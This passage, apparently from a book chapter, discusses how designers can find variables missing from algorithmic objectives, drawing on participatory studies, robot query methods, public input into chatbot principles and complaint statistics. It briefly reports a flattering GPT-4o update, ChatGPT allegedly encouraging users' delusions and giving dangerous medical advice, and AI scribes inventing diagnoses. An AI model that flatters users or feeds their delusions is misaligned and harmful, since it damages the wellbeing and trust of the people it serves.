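The car diagram's warning that its categories "probably don't cover all possibilities" evidently wasn't enough, but a stronger warning works better. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked 295 MBA students to list their objectives for an internship. The students named 6.4 on average, and each then received one of six prompts to try again.

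| Prompt for the second attempt | Average number added |
|---|---|
| Review your list and add anything you missed | 0.55 |
| Research shows that people miss over half, so add any more | 2.77 |
| The same warning, and add at least three | 3.08 |
| The same warning, and add at least six | 3.90 |
| The same warning, and add at least nine | 4.87 |
| The same warning, with four categories to consider | 3.56 |

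Only a fifth of the students who were simply asked to review their objectives added any. The warning also stated that the objectives people miss are as important as those they name. This turned out to be right, as the added objectives scored 7.2 for importance and the original ones 7.3.

Categories seem to help most on a second attempt. In another of these experiments, doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic first named 44% of the objectives they later ticked. This rose to 57% after a second attempt using categories such as personal objectives after graduating. Part of that gain probably came from having another try.

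Giving people examples of objectives can make them overlook others. Students who saw four sample objectives for choosing an MBA later recognized 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who saw none. Three of the four samples concerned reputation or rankings, which may have kept people thinking about prestige. Similarly, a clinic that opens a meeting by giving waiting times as an example could hear mainly about waiting times.

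Bond and colleagues recommend that people write their lists alone and try to double the number of items before discussing them or looking at anyone else's. The clinic would therefore keep its chart of factors out of sight until the patients had finished. It could then show them the chart, since people recognize far more than they recall.

### What a fixed list can't reveal

Many designers skip the open question and go straight to asking people to rank or compare a fixed set of options. Suppose the clinic shows a panel pairs of imaginary patients, described only by their expected health gain $H$ and their age $A$, and asks who should get the place. It fits the answers with a score

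$$S = w_1 H + w_2 A.$$

A thousand more comparisons would give better estimates of $w_1$ and $w_2$, but no set of answers could produce a weight for travel. The panel's knowledge of travel is hidden context, and it may even do damage. If the members suspect that older patients find the journey harder, they will tend to choose younger ones, and the model will learn a negative weight for age. A 75-year-old who lives next door to the clinic then loses her place, even though she can get there easily.

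Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, describe a real system with this limitation. From 2011, families in San Francisco could rank any of the district's 72 elementary schools, and an algorithm matched children to schools, satisfying the rankings as far as places allowed. The families' input had the same form, although the system wasn't a learned one. A parent who had no car and lived in a neighborhood without a school bus route could only rank a distant school lower. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good programs in low-resource neighborhoods, with places protected for local children, which families couldn't express by ranking the existing schools.

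In 2018 the school board voted to redesign the system, after widespread dissatisfaction among families and evidence that schools remained segregated. Giving every child their first choice wouldn't have ended the segregation. Robertson and Salehi don't reject rankings altogether, and think rankings can build trust among people with roughly equal power and resources. They suggest letting families weigh factors such as closeness to home or language programmes, and deciding through public discussion which factors go on the list.

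Comparisons can also change what people care about. One practitioner interviewed for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) had worked on a system for allocating resources. Participants might begin by thinking only about access in their own area, then wonder during the comparisons whether they should also consider poverty and income, which might matter to other people. By the end, many had very different priorities. This benefit resembles what the master list did for the business students, but it extends only to factors that a designer has already included. The changing priorities also make the fitted weights harder to interpret, because early and late answers express different views.

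Open questions to affected people can reveal a variable missing from the objective, and asking them to compare it with others on a fixed list can then show how much it matters.

### Open questions about housing and child welfare

In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI Used in Homeless Services*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) used a more open method to study an algorithm that a US county had used for over two years to decide who gets scarce housing. The algorithm uses government records to predict whether a person who stays homeless will, within a year, visit an emergency room more than four times, have a mental health hospital stay paid for by Medicaid, or be booked into jail. People at higher risk get a higher score, from 1 to 10, and the score determines which waiting list they are put on.

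The 21 participants were 12 people who were or had been homeless, four county workers and five people from non-profit services. Each had a private session of nearly two hours and read eight short comic strips, one for each stage of building the algorithm, such as choosing what to predict or which data to use. Each strip set up a decision and left a panel blank for the participant's own ideas. The researchers then shared some anonymous ideas from other participants, and revealed what the county had done only afterwards, so that people could think of their own answers first. The comic format also allowed people who read poorly to take part.

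Several participants objected to the algorithm once they learned what it predicted. A formerly homeless participant said it seemed to favor people who cause problems for others over those who are "suffering internally". A service provider thought it measured "financial cost to systems that have power" more than harm to people. Someone who sleeps in a car, avoids hospitals and never gets arrested could be in a terrible state and still score low. Hospital stays and jail bookings are a bad proxy if the county wants to measure the harm of homelessness. If it wants to save public money, as some participants suspected, the objective leaves out the person's own suffering.

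Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly parents whom child protection agencies had investigated and people who worked in the system. The participants discussed models that predict the risk of abuse or neglect from official records. Of the 32 who answered a survey question about whether current models would improve outcomes, 19 disagreed, five agreed and eight were neutral.

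One participant, who had been in foster care and now ran a private agency, said that six past cases on a family's record might show that the agency had failed to help six times, while the model would count them as a sign of danger in the home. She wanted the model to include who the social worker was and what help the family had received. Ten participants wanted models to count families' strengths too. Ten, including three from that group, wanted models not to use zip codes or demographic data. This fits the earlier result that adding neighborhood as a variable can make a model's decisions worse when the model is trained to predict a bad proxy.

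| System | What people said was missing | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| School assignment | Transport, and good programmes close to home | Missing inputs and missing options |
| Housing | Suffering that doesn't lead to hospital or jail | Bad proxy or missing term |
| Housing | Whether people's lives improve after they get help | Missing term in the evaluation |
| Child welfare | The worker, the help given and who reported the family | Missing inputs |
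| Child welfare | What a family does well | Missing input |
| Child welfare | Harm from surveillance and investigation | Missing term |

These criticisms are specific, and most came from people with no technical training. But both studies were small, and neither can give a miss rate. The child welfare workshops excluded anyone under 18 and included only one former foster youth and one adoptee, so the children the system is meant to protect had almost no say. Parents have more reason to notice harm from needless investigations than harm from investigations that never happened, so a designer who added only the parents' concerns might create a new omission.

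Both research teams worked independently of the agencies, so no agency had promised to act on their findings. Some housing participants rejected the idea of ranking people for a basic need, and some of the parents and workers wanted to abolish the child welfare system rather than improve it. Such an objection may be the most important one people raise, but a designer can't add it to the score as another term.

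### Systems that ask

In all of these studies, a researcher had to decide when to ask. Some work in robotics tries to automate that decision. Andreea Bobu and co-authors developed a way for a robot arm to detect when a person is correcting it for a reason its objective leaves out. The arm scores its movements on a list of known features, such as height above the table. When someone pushes it, the software calculates the smallest push that would have changed those features by the same amount. If the real push took much more effort, the person was probably trying to change something that isn't on the list.

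Suppose a robot arm is carrying coffee over a laptop, and its owner pushes it sideways with an effort of 9. The push also raises the arm slightly, but an effort of 1 would have been enough for that. Because the features the robot already knows explain little of the push, its software shouldn't conclude that the owner cares about height. In the 2021 method Feature Expansive Reward Learning, the robot asks for a demonstration instead. The owner guides the arm several times from above the laptop to a point well clear of it. A small neural network learns a quantity that falls along each of these paths, and the robot adds it to its objective.

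This is one of the few methods that can add a variable its designers never thought of. But the robot can't easily tell a clumsy push from a meaningful one, and it can only learn features that depend on something it senses. It also needs a person close enough to push it. The clinic could use the same idea. If it expects 5% of patients to refuse a place, but 20% of those from one village do and nothing in its records explains the difference, a nurse should call them and ask why.

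Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh took a more cautious approach in 2018. Their robot has a list of things its actions might change but isn't told which changes people mind. It treats all the doubtful ones as forbidden until it asks, and it picks its questions to reduce the worst possible regret, meaning how much better it could have done with all the answers. Suppose a safe route takes 20 minutes, crossing a carpet would cut that to 10, and moving a box would cut it to 18. If the robot can ask only one question, it asks about the carpet, because its regret is then at most 2 minutes. If it asked about the box instead, it might take 20 minutes when it could have crossed the carpet and taken 10, a regret of 10.

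Asking first prevents damage that would happen before anyone could correct the robot. But the robot can ask only about things in its description of the room. If that description leaves out noise, the robot won't ask whether anyone is asleep. The answer also depends on who is asked, since the owner may approve a muddy route across a carpet that someone else has to clean.

### Public input into chatbot rules

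Companies have tried asking the public on a larger scale. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 US adults to help write a constitution, the list of principles Anthropic uses to train its models. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

To choose among the statements, the organizers grouped people with similar voting patterns and looked for agreement across the groups. Each statement's score is roughly the product of the shares who agree in each group. With two groups, a statement supported by 90% of one and 80% of the other scores $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. A statement supported by 95% of the first group and 30% of the second scores only 0.29, however large the first group is.

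The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half, but put more emphasis on objectivity and on being accessible to people with disabilities. A small model that Anthropic trained on the public's principles did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on the company's, and showed less social bias. The exercise also revealed an omission in Anthropic's principles, which the company later repaired by adding the public's principle on disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

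The disability principle succeeded because plenty of people without disabilities agreed with it. If a concern affects 3% of people, and the rest don't understand it or would have to pay for it, it will score badly under any rule that rewards broad agreement. Such a rule is sensible for choosing principles that everyone has to live with, but when the goal is to find missing terms, it is likely to discard some of the most useful suggestions. An organizer should therefore keep and read the rejected statements.

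OpenAI's 2025 exercise relied more on ranking. The company asked over 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions and explain their choices, then compared the results with its Model Spec. People largely agreed with the document. OpenAI revised parts of it where they didn't, but declined to allow political content tailored to particular groups because of the risk of large-scale personalized persuasion. The rankings could show where the existing rules were unpopular, but only the written explanations could reveal a consideration the rules had missed.

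Both exercises had the advantage of consulting the public, not just people rating their own conversations. Someone who is quarrelling with a ChatGPT user can't rate the user's conversations about the quarrel, but a survey could reach them. Anthropic's survey was less likely to do so because it screened for people with some familiarity with AI.

### Estimating how much is still missing

A designer who has consulted a panel still needs to know whether to consult another. Ecologists face a similar question when they count fish. They mark one catch, release it, and see how many fish in the next catch have marks. Suppose one panel of patients lists 20 concerns about the clinic's ranking, another panel lists 15 without seeing the first list, and 10 concerns are on both. The later panel found half of the earlier panel's concerns, so it probably finds about half of all concerns. If its 15 are half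 of the total, the total is 30:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

Together the panels have named $20 + 15 - 10 = 25$ different concerns, which leaves about five unnamed. The estimate is imprecise because the numbers are so small, and the usual margin of error allows a total of up to about 36.

The method, called capture-recapture, assumes that the panels work independently and that every concern is equally easy to think of. Suppose instead that there are 50 concerns. Ten are so obvious that both panels name them. The other 40 are obscure, and one panel names a quarter of them while the other names an eighth. The lists again have 20 and 15 concerns, with about 11 in common. The formula gives a total of about 27, so the clinic would think it had missed three concerns when it had missed 26.

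Shared blind spots make this worse. If both panels meet at the clinic, neither may include patients who can't get there. Concerns that neither panel could have named don't affect the lists or the estimate. The best protection is to make the panels as different as possible, for example by holding one at the clinic and another by telephone with people who have missed appointments. If their lists barely overlap, the estimate rises, as it should.

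Someone also has to decide which concerns match. If "getting there" and "losing a day's pay" count as the same concern, the overlap grows and the estimate falls. With eight matches instead of ten, the estimated total would rise to 37.5. The estimate includes concerns of every kind, even false alarms.

When there are many lists, a standard method from the statistician Anne Chao uses the number of items that only one person named and the number that exactly two people named to estimate how many are still missing. In the Seagate interviews, three objectives were named by only one executive and seven by exactly two, which gives an estimate of $3^2 / (2 \times 7) \approx 0.6$ missing objectives. By this measure, the 12 executives together named nearly all the objectives, though each named about a third. But only one of them gave any objective concerning society, although the interviews covered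 the subject. No customer or junior employee took part, so the estimate applies only to what executives like these would think of.

### Whether anyone has to listen

Mona Sloane and co-authors warn in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) of "participation-washing", where an organization gets credit for consulting people without giving them any influence. They add that much so-called participation is unacknowledged work, such as labelling data. Abeba Birhane and co-authors similarly point out in *Power to the People?* (2022) that participation has a long history of serving those who already hold power.

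The housing study contains some support for this. Service providers remembered a couple of sessions that introduced the algorithm before its launch, with no follow-up. The questionnaire it replaced had been intrusive and slow, but at least once a year they could discuss adding new questions to it. After the change, those conversations stopped, and county workers told Kuo and colleagues that there was considerable doubt within the county that people without AI expertise could give useful feedback on the algorithm. (Even an annual review might be too slow for a system that changes people's lives faster than that.)

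Participants' influence can also get lost inside a project. The practitioner in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* who described the shifting priorities worked on the algorithm and "hardly got to talk to" the participants. User research specialists dealt with them instead, so anything the specialists didn't write down never reached the person choosing the variables.

Some participants in the child welfare workshops questioned whom the study would serve. One suspected that the makers of the models were running it to learn what objections to prepare for. Another asked the lead researcher whether the work would help families or just his career. Stapleton and colleagues, who ran the study without agency involvement or funding, say such suspicions seem justified because so much earlier research had served the agencies.

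Defenders of participation can accept most of this and still disagree about what it implies. Birhane and her co-authors want participation to give people more power, and they don't want less of it. The housing study responds directly to officials who think ordinary people have nothing useful to say about an algorithm. A consultation can also leave a record even if it changes nothing. The patient group's 2015 warning about the liver score didn't stop the scheme, but it made it much harder to claim later that nobody could have foreseen the harm to younger patients.

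The critics are right that finding an omission does not repair it. If a panel identifies half of a system's serious omissions and the agency acts on a fifth of what it hears, only a tenth get repaired. Even if better questions helped the panel find every omission, that share would rise only to a fifth. As a modest safeguard, the agency could publish every concern with its reply, so that outsiders could see what it had refused and why. People with no formal role can sometimes have more influence than those an agency consults. In St. Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers organized against an algorithm meant to identify children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system and blocked it.

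## Complaints and incident reports after deployment

The parents and teachers in St. Paul objected before the algorithm could affect any children. Most people hear about a system only after it has affected them, if at all, and they usually object by complaining. It is easier to complain about a harm that has happened than to predict one. But a complaint has to get through several steps before it can change a learned objective, and it can fail at any of them.

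### From harm to repair

The person harmed has to notice the harm, blame the system for it and report it. Someone then has to combine that report with similar ones, and someone who controls the system has to act on the result.

Suppose several clinics use the same ranking, and it wrongly passes over 1,000 patients. If 20% of them find out, half of those blame the ranking, and 10% of those complain, the clinics receive

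$$1{,}000 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 10$$

complaints. A campaign that doubled people's willingness to complain would raise this to 20. A letter telling every patient her result would raise it to 50, even if nobody became more willing to complain. When most people don't know that a system scored them, telling them may do more good than a better complaint form.

When an objective leaves out a variable, people can feel the harm keenly without their complaints reaching anyone who can fix it. Suppose a clinic ranks patients for places without considering travel time. A distant patient who gets a place knows how long she spends on the bus, but she has probably never heard of the ranking, so she complains to the bus company. If she does write to the clinic, a clerk may file her letter under "transport", where nobody responsible for the ranking will read it. If ten clinics get one such letter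 each, all ten can reasonably treat it as a one-off. The Apple Card complaints were unusually easy to make because the couples could compare two credit limits and knew which company had set them.

### How few victims complain

To measure a reporting rate, researchers need a list of everyone who was harmed, and complaint offices almost never have one. Raval, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), found nine US fraud cases where the companies' customer databases listed the victims. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) compares these victims with the complaints in Consumer Sentinel, a database that pools complaints to government agencies and private bodies such as the Better Business Bureaus.

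| Scheme | Victims | Complaints per 1,000 victims | Approximate average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed company | 12,311,307 | 0.35 | $40–$90 |
| Payday loan applications (Ideal) | 2,010,169 | 0.70 | $30–$40 |
| Dietary supplements | 681,124 | 0.95 | $90 |
| Computer security scans | 304,493 | 3.5 | $60 |
| Payday loan applications (Platinum) | 69,576 | 7.3 | $110 |
| Business opportunity (AdvStrategy) | 11,361 | 28.3 | $2,200 |
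| Business coaching | 6,696 | 28.8 | $1,600–$8,000 |
| Money transfers for imposter scams | 2,641 | 109.4 | $500 |
| Business opportunity (MoneyNow) | 1,801 | 143.8 | $2,800 |

The five schemes with losses of about $110 or less drew a combined 0.5 complaints per 1,000 victims, compared with 39 per 1,000 for the three business schemes. Even in the case with the highest complaint rate, about 86% of victims filed no complaint that reached the database, though some may have complained only to the company.

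These rates are probably higher than for a typical fraud, because Raval could use only cases that the authorities had pursued and that had at least 150 complaints. The victims had also lost money, and the charge usually appeared on a bank statement. Someone whom a hospital's ranking passes over has no such record, so I expect omissions in learned objectives to produce fewer complaints per person harmed, at least where the harm is similar in size.

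### Who stays silent

Raval then compared the areas where victims and complainants lived. As the Black share of a zip code's residents rose from 0% to 100%, complaints relative to victims fell by 61%, after adjusting for income, education and other local characteristics. For the Hispanic share, they fell by 43%. The decline with the Black share appeared in all nine cases and was statistically significant in six. The decline with the Hispanic share was significant in five, and two cases showed small and very uncertain increases. The data describe areas, not individuals, so they can't show the race of the people who complained.

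Victims in these areas may have been less likely to realize what had happened or to know where to complain. If so, the gap should shrink when people lose thousands of dollars, since they would certainly notice and have good reason to find out. The gap for the Black share was larger in the business schemes (80%) than in the small-loss ones (52%). The gap for the Hispanic share was smaller in the business schemes (47% against 76%) but still substantial.

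Raval also doubts that distrust of government is the cause, because complaints to the private Better Business Bureaus showed similar patterns. I think this evidence is weaker, because the fall for the Black share was 82% for complaints to government and 51% for complaints to the bureaus, as we would expect if distrust of government were the cause. But in the one case with plenty of complaints of both kinds, the figures were much closer, at 70% and 63%. Raval favors the broader explanation that some people feel excluded from society and don't expect a complaint to help people like them. If that is right, advertising the complaint line will bring in more complaints without closing the gap.

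### Reweighting complaints

Raval's remedy is to give more weight to complaints from areas where fewer victims complain. For each area,

$$\text{victim rate} = \text{complaint rate} \times \frac{\text{victim rate}}{\text{complaint rate}}.$$

Raval uses the nine cases to estimate the fraction on the right for an area with given demographics, and this estimate is the weight. For example, if complaints per victim are 61% lower in one area than in an otherwise identical one, each complaint from the first area counts $1/0.39$, or about 2.6, times as much. Raval scales the weights so that the median zip code gets 1, and the median for majority-Black zip codes is then 1.97.

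In the raw fraud complaints for 2015, areas that were almost entirely Black had a complaint rate 30% to 40% higher than areas with no Black residents. After weighting, their implied victimization rate was about 3.5 times that of areas with no Black residents. Almost entirely Hispanic areas had about half the raw complaint rate of areas with no Hispanic residents, but a weighted rate 10% higher.

This assumes that people respond to other harms roughly as they responded to these nine frauds. Complaint patterns also vary between agencies, so each agency would need its own weights. In a companion paper, Raval finds that the CFPB gets much higher rates of complaints from Black and college-educated areas than the FTC or the Better Business Bureaus do. Weighting also can't reveal a missing term if everyone who knows about it stays silent, because there are no complaints to weight.

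### Estimating silence without a list of victims

Cities have a similar problem with reports of fallen trees and broken street lights, because a neighborhood that reports few may have few problems or few people who report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, distinguish these cases by using duplicate reports, which show how readily people report a problem that is known to exist.

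Suppose that after somebody reports a problem, further reports of it arrive every 5 days on average in one neighborhood and every 20 days in another. If reports arrive at random and at a steady rate, the average wait for the first report is also 5 days in one and 20 in the other. If a problem lasts 10 days and then goes away by itself, the chance that nobody reports it is $e^{-10/5}$, or 14%, in the first neighborhood and $e^{-10/20}$, or 61%, in the second. With 100 such problems in each neighborhood, the city would learn of about 86 in the first and 39 in the second. In New York and Chicago, reporting rates estimated with this method differed widely between neighborhoods, and the differences corresponded to socioeconomic disparities.

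Counting duplicate reports works for a fallen tree because many people walk past it. Usually only one person sees a particular loan denial or chatbot conversation, so there are no duplicates to count. Another method is easier to transfer. In *Scaling the Queue* (2026), Agostini, Pierson and Garg combined more than 9.6 million reports from New York residents with the city's own inspection ratings, which are sparser but don't depend on anyone choosing to complain. They found that higher-income neighborhoods report problems at higher rates. A clinic could do something similar by calling a random sample of patients, including some it had passed over, and asking how they were. Comparing their answers with the complaints file would give a rough reporting rate. The calls might also reveal directly what the objective leaves out, in which case the clinic would hardly need the complaints.

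### Testing whether a group is over-represented

Another method accepts that the reporting rate is unknown and asks how much it could distort the results. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare a group's share of the reports, $\mu_G$, with its share of everyone who dealt with the system, $\mu_G^0$. If the group is over-represented by a factor of at least $\beta$, and it files at most $b$ times the average number of reports per harm, then

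$$\mu_G \ge \beta\,\mu_G^0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad RR_G \ge \frac{\beta}{b},$$

where the relative risk, $RR_G$, is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. The reasoning is that a group can be over-represented because it suffers more harm or because it files more reports per harm. Dividing by the largest factor that reporting could account for leaves the part that must come from harm.

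Suppose a group makes up 10% of a lender's applicants and 17.5% of the people who report unfair denials. The ratio of these shares is $\beta = 1.75$. If the group's members file at most 1.25 times as many reports per unfair denial as the average applicant, their relative risk is at least $1.75/1.25 = 1.4$, meaning the lender unfairly denies them at least 40% more often than the average applicant.

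Reports arrive one at a time, and someone who checks for a pattern after each report will eventually find one by chance. Dai and colleagues limit this risk with a test based on betting. For each group, an imaginary gambler starts with \$1 and bets repeatedly that the next report will come from that group. If the threshold is 20% of reports, a fair bet could multiply the money by 1.4 when the report comes from the group and by 0.9 when it doesn't. If the group files exactly 20% of reports, the average result is $0.2 \times 1.4 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1$, so the gambler can get rich only by luck. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on the chance of any false alarm, the test flags a group when its gambler reaches \$290. If the group files 40% of reports, this takes about 80 reports with these bets. The actual test adjusts the size of the bets as reports arrive.

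### Vaccine reports and simulated mortgage reports

The researchers ran the betting test on reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination, taken from VAERS, the US vaccine safety system. With $\beta = 2$, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. Published studies confirmed young men as the most affected group only later. However, the researchers already knew to look at myocarditis, whereas someone running the test in early 2021 would have needed doctors' case studies to suggest it.

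They also used 2019 mortgage data, which The Markup had analyzed, to see whether complaints from rejected applicants could have exposed racial disparities. No complaints existed, so they simulated them. They defined harm as being denied a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and the 115 groups were combinations of race, sex and age. The table shows the average number of reports before the betting test flagged a group, and that group's true relative risk.

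| Who reports | Reports, $\beta=1.2$ | True relative risk | Reports, $\beta=1.8$ | True relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone denied a loan | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test found groups that lenders had treated worse, even when most reports came from people whose denials weren't the kind it was meant to detect. But the simulated applicants were far more willing to report than the victims Raval studied. Collecting 519 reports would take about a million denials at a rate of 0.5 reports per 1,000 people, and about 13,000 at 39 per 1,000.

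The guarantee also depends on $b$, which nobody can estimate from the reports alone. In the three simulations, the group that over-reported most filed 1.4, 2.3 and 2.7 times as many reports per harm as average, so assuming 1.25 would have been too low each time. With $b = 2.7$, over-representation of 1.75 guarantees only that the relative risk is at least 0.65, which is no evidence of extra harm. A faster version of the test made this kind of error once, when $\beta = 1.6$ and the people reporting were mostly struggling applicants. It flagged groups whose true relative risk averaged 1.05.

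Underreporting distorts the test in the opposite direction. If a group suffers harm at twice the average rate but files 0.4 times as many reports per harm as average, its share of the reports is 0.8 times its share of the population. The test won't flag the group, and a careless reader might conclude that the system treats it well.

### What the test can't show

An alarm shows which group is suffering more harm, but not which variable is missing. Suppose the clinic's test flags women over 70. Travel might be harder for them, their past spending might understate their illness, or one nurse might be rude to them. The clinic would know which patients to call, but it would still have to work out the cause.

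The test also works only for groups whose share of the whole population is known. The clinic doesn't record who owns a car, so it can't test whether people without one are over-represented. If they are spread evenly across ages and sexes, the groups it can test will all look normal. This seriously limits the test's use for finding omitted variables, because they are often things that nobody recorded.

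Comparing each group's share of the reports with its share of the population can't reveal a harm that falls equally on every group, because the two shares match. Flattery from a chatbot could easily be such a harm. Analysts using VAERS catch some evenly spread harms by comparing the total number of reports with the number expected without the vaccine. A new lending model or chatbot has no such baseline, so anyone looking for an omitted variable that harms all groups equally mostly has to read what people wrote.

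### Reading six million complaints

The CFPB's complaint system is the obvious place to try this for lending. The agency received about 352,400 complaints in 2019, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). But 88% of the 2025 complaints concerned credit reports and similar records, and only 30,416, fewer than one in 200, concerned mortgages.

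Many of the rest may not describe real errors. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* quotes a June 2026 statement in which the agency linked the surge to AI tools and to businesses that dispute accurate information to raise people's credit scores. Companies returned about 469,800 of the 2025 complaints as suspected fraud, but a single credit bureau made more than 90% of those returns, so the figure may partly reflect that bureau's policy. Companies also reported giving some non-monetary relief, such as a correction, in 40% of the credit-reporting complaints sent to them, which would be surprising if nearly all the complaints were spurious.

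*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information* (2025) estimates that language models had helped write roughly 18% of the text in financial complaints by late 2024. A complaint drafted by a chatbot can still be true, and the help may matter most to people who don't write English well. But it makes complaints harder to count. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) describes software that credit bureaus use to reject batches of complaints that share phrases and sentences. Near-identical complaints could come from a business sending the same letter for many clients, or from many people with the same problem who asked the same chatbot for help. If the software can't distinguish these cases, it will reject some of the best evidence of a systematic fault.

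In June 2026 the CFPB changed its complaint system to reduce misuse. Orrick's *CFPB announces changes to address ‘flaws’ in consumer complaint system* (2026) lists two-factor authentication, new disclosures when a third party is involved, and plans to check addresses. These measures seem sensible, since an analyst counting victims needs to know that they are real. The agency also reminds people to take a dispute to the credit bureau before complaining to the CFPB. In a statement published by the National Association of Consumer Advocates, Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center objected that the law creating the agency does not require this and that the change looked like an attempt to stifle complaints. Whatever the motive, people can give up at this extra step.

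On August 14, the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing complaints in consumers' own words, an option people had had for over a decade, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Ends Publication of Consumer Complaint Narratives and Data Visualizations* (2026). This change matters for finding omissions. The CFPB argues that the narratives are unverified and offer a "less-than-representative sample of one-sided experiences". It still collects complaints and shares them with other regulators, and it has moved the narratives it had already published to its online reading room. In *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*, Jacobs (2026) replies that, in Jacobs's experience as a reporter at ProPublica, the narratives repeatedly helped to reveal larger problems.

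The agency is right that complaints aren't representative, as Raval's results confirm, so they shouldn't be used to estimate how common a problem is. This matters much less when they are used to discover that a problem exists, because a single accurate complaint can do that. The other published fields, such as the product and the type of issue, come from fixed lists. A renter can explain in her own words that eight years of rent payments counted for nothing, but choices from those lists are unlikely to convey it.

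### Incident databases and aggregated reports

Several public databases collect reports of AI harms. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, explain why these databases are little help in evaluating a specific system. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions about any AI system, but most are news events, and the OECD's monitor gathers its incidents from news headlines. One typical entry concerned police in New Orleans using banned facial-recognition software, which was a misuse of the software rather than a fault in its output. Researchers can count such events by type and severity, but they can't work out how often a given lender's model fails. An omitted variable also has to make the news before these databases record it, so somebody must already have noticed the omission.

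The paper proposes a different mechanism, aggregated individual reporting. It collects reports about one system from anyone that system affects, combines them over time, and specifies in advance what pattern would lead to action. VAERS already works roughly like this for vaccines, but the CFPB mostly forwards each complaint to the company concerned and checks that the company replies. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from patterns in the CFPB's complaints. Jacobs, however, writes that federal investigators and regulators have used them to spot problems, so the CFPB may differ less from VAERS than the paper suggests.

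Who runs a reporting system affects what it can achieve. A company that collects reports about its own chatbot knows when it changed the model and can fix it, but it can also ignore the results or keep them secret. An outside group can bring in journalists or lawyers, but it sees only what people send and often runs out of money. Statistics from FairFare, a tool that collects pay data from rideshare drivers, helped drivers organize and influenced legislation. Mozilla's study of recommended YouTube videos that people regretted watching had a less certain effect, because YouTube never said whether it changed anything in response.

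Social media can act as an informal incident-reporting system, as it did before OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update. Dai and colleagues think that likes and reposts helped by showing how many people agreed. They contrast this with Reddit threads from about the same time, in which people described relatives developing spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Those accounts reached national magazines but led to no comparably decisive response. The delusions were also much harder to fix than a bad update, so it isn't clear how much the format of the complaints mattered. But people clearly can't rely on social media to draw attention to faults that affect few users or look dull in a screenshot.

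### What happened when doctors could report

Public mechanisms of this kind for AI are not yet widely used, but a study at a large US hospital system gives some idea of what one would collect. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) analyzed feedback on a tool that listens to appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. Doctors could comment on each note in the app. Across 50,123 appointments, they left written feedback on 467, or 0.93%. Of the 470 doctors, 415 never left any, and one wrote 151 of the comments, almost a third.

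The comments did reveal dangerous errors. Of the 390 safety-related comments, 72 concerned medication, including wrong names and doses. Others described diagnoses the tool had invented or discussions of surgical risks it had left out. But the counts are a poor guide to how common each error is. A cluster of 67 comments about sleep medicine seems to come largely from one prolific specialist. The 0.93% isn't an error rate either, because doctors may correct a mistake without reporting it.

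Although these doctors had the draft in front of them, knew which tool had produced it, and could report a fault without leaving the app, most of them reported nothing. The patients, who would suffer from a wrong dose, weren't part of the reporting system. The study grouped the comments afterward, so it doesn't show whether live monitoring would have caught a problem in time.

Even a report that someone reads can be misclassified. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes another AI scribe, whose developers linked each of 107 comments to an investigation and classified the outcome. One category, "customer education", covers cases where the system works as designed but the user expected something else. That is reasonable when a doctor has missed a button, but a system whose objective is missing a term also works as designed. If the clinic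 used the same categories, it might well put a complaint about the bus under "customer education" and send the patient an explanation of how the ranking works. The scribe's developers also have a category for requests that need a new capability, which would suit the complaint better if somebody recognized it as a request.

### Complaints with legal force

A legal right to complain can oblige somebody to receive a report. Dai, Gradu and colleagues point to Articles 85 and 87 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. Article 85 allows anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act to complain to the authority that supervises the market, and Article 87 covers reports of violations and the protection of those who make them. The 2024 text scheduled both to apply from August 2, 2026. A person doesn't have to use the system to complain about it. But the complaint must concern a violation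 of the Act, and an objective can leave out something important without violating any rule. The distant patient would have to find a rule that the clinic had broken, but nobody wrote one that covers her problem.

Other complaints have reached court. Tech Policy Press reported in October 2026 that eight US state attorneys general had sued OpenAI, four months after Florida did. They allege that the company misrepresented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI defends its protections for young users. The accusations about delusions resemble what people described on Reddit in the spring of 2025. A lawsuit is a slow way to report a fault, but it can force a company to hand over internal documents, which might show what it measured and what it left out.

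## Red-teaming by affected groups

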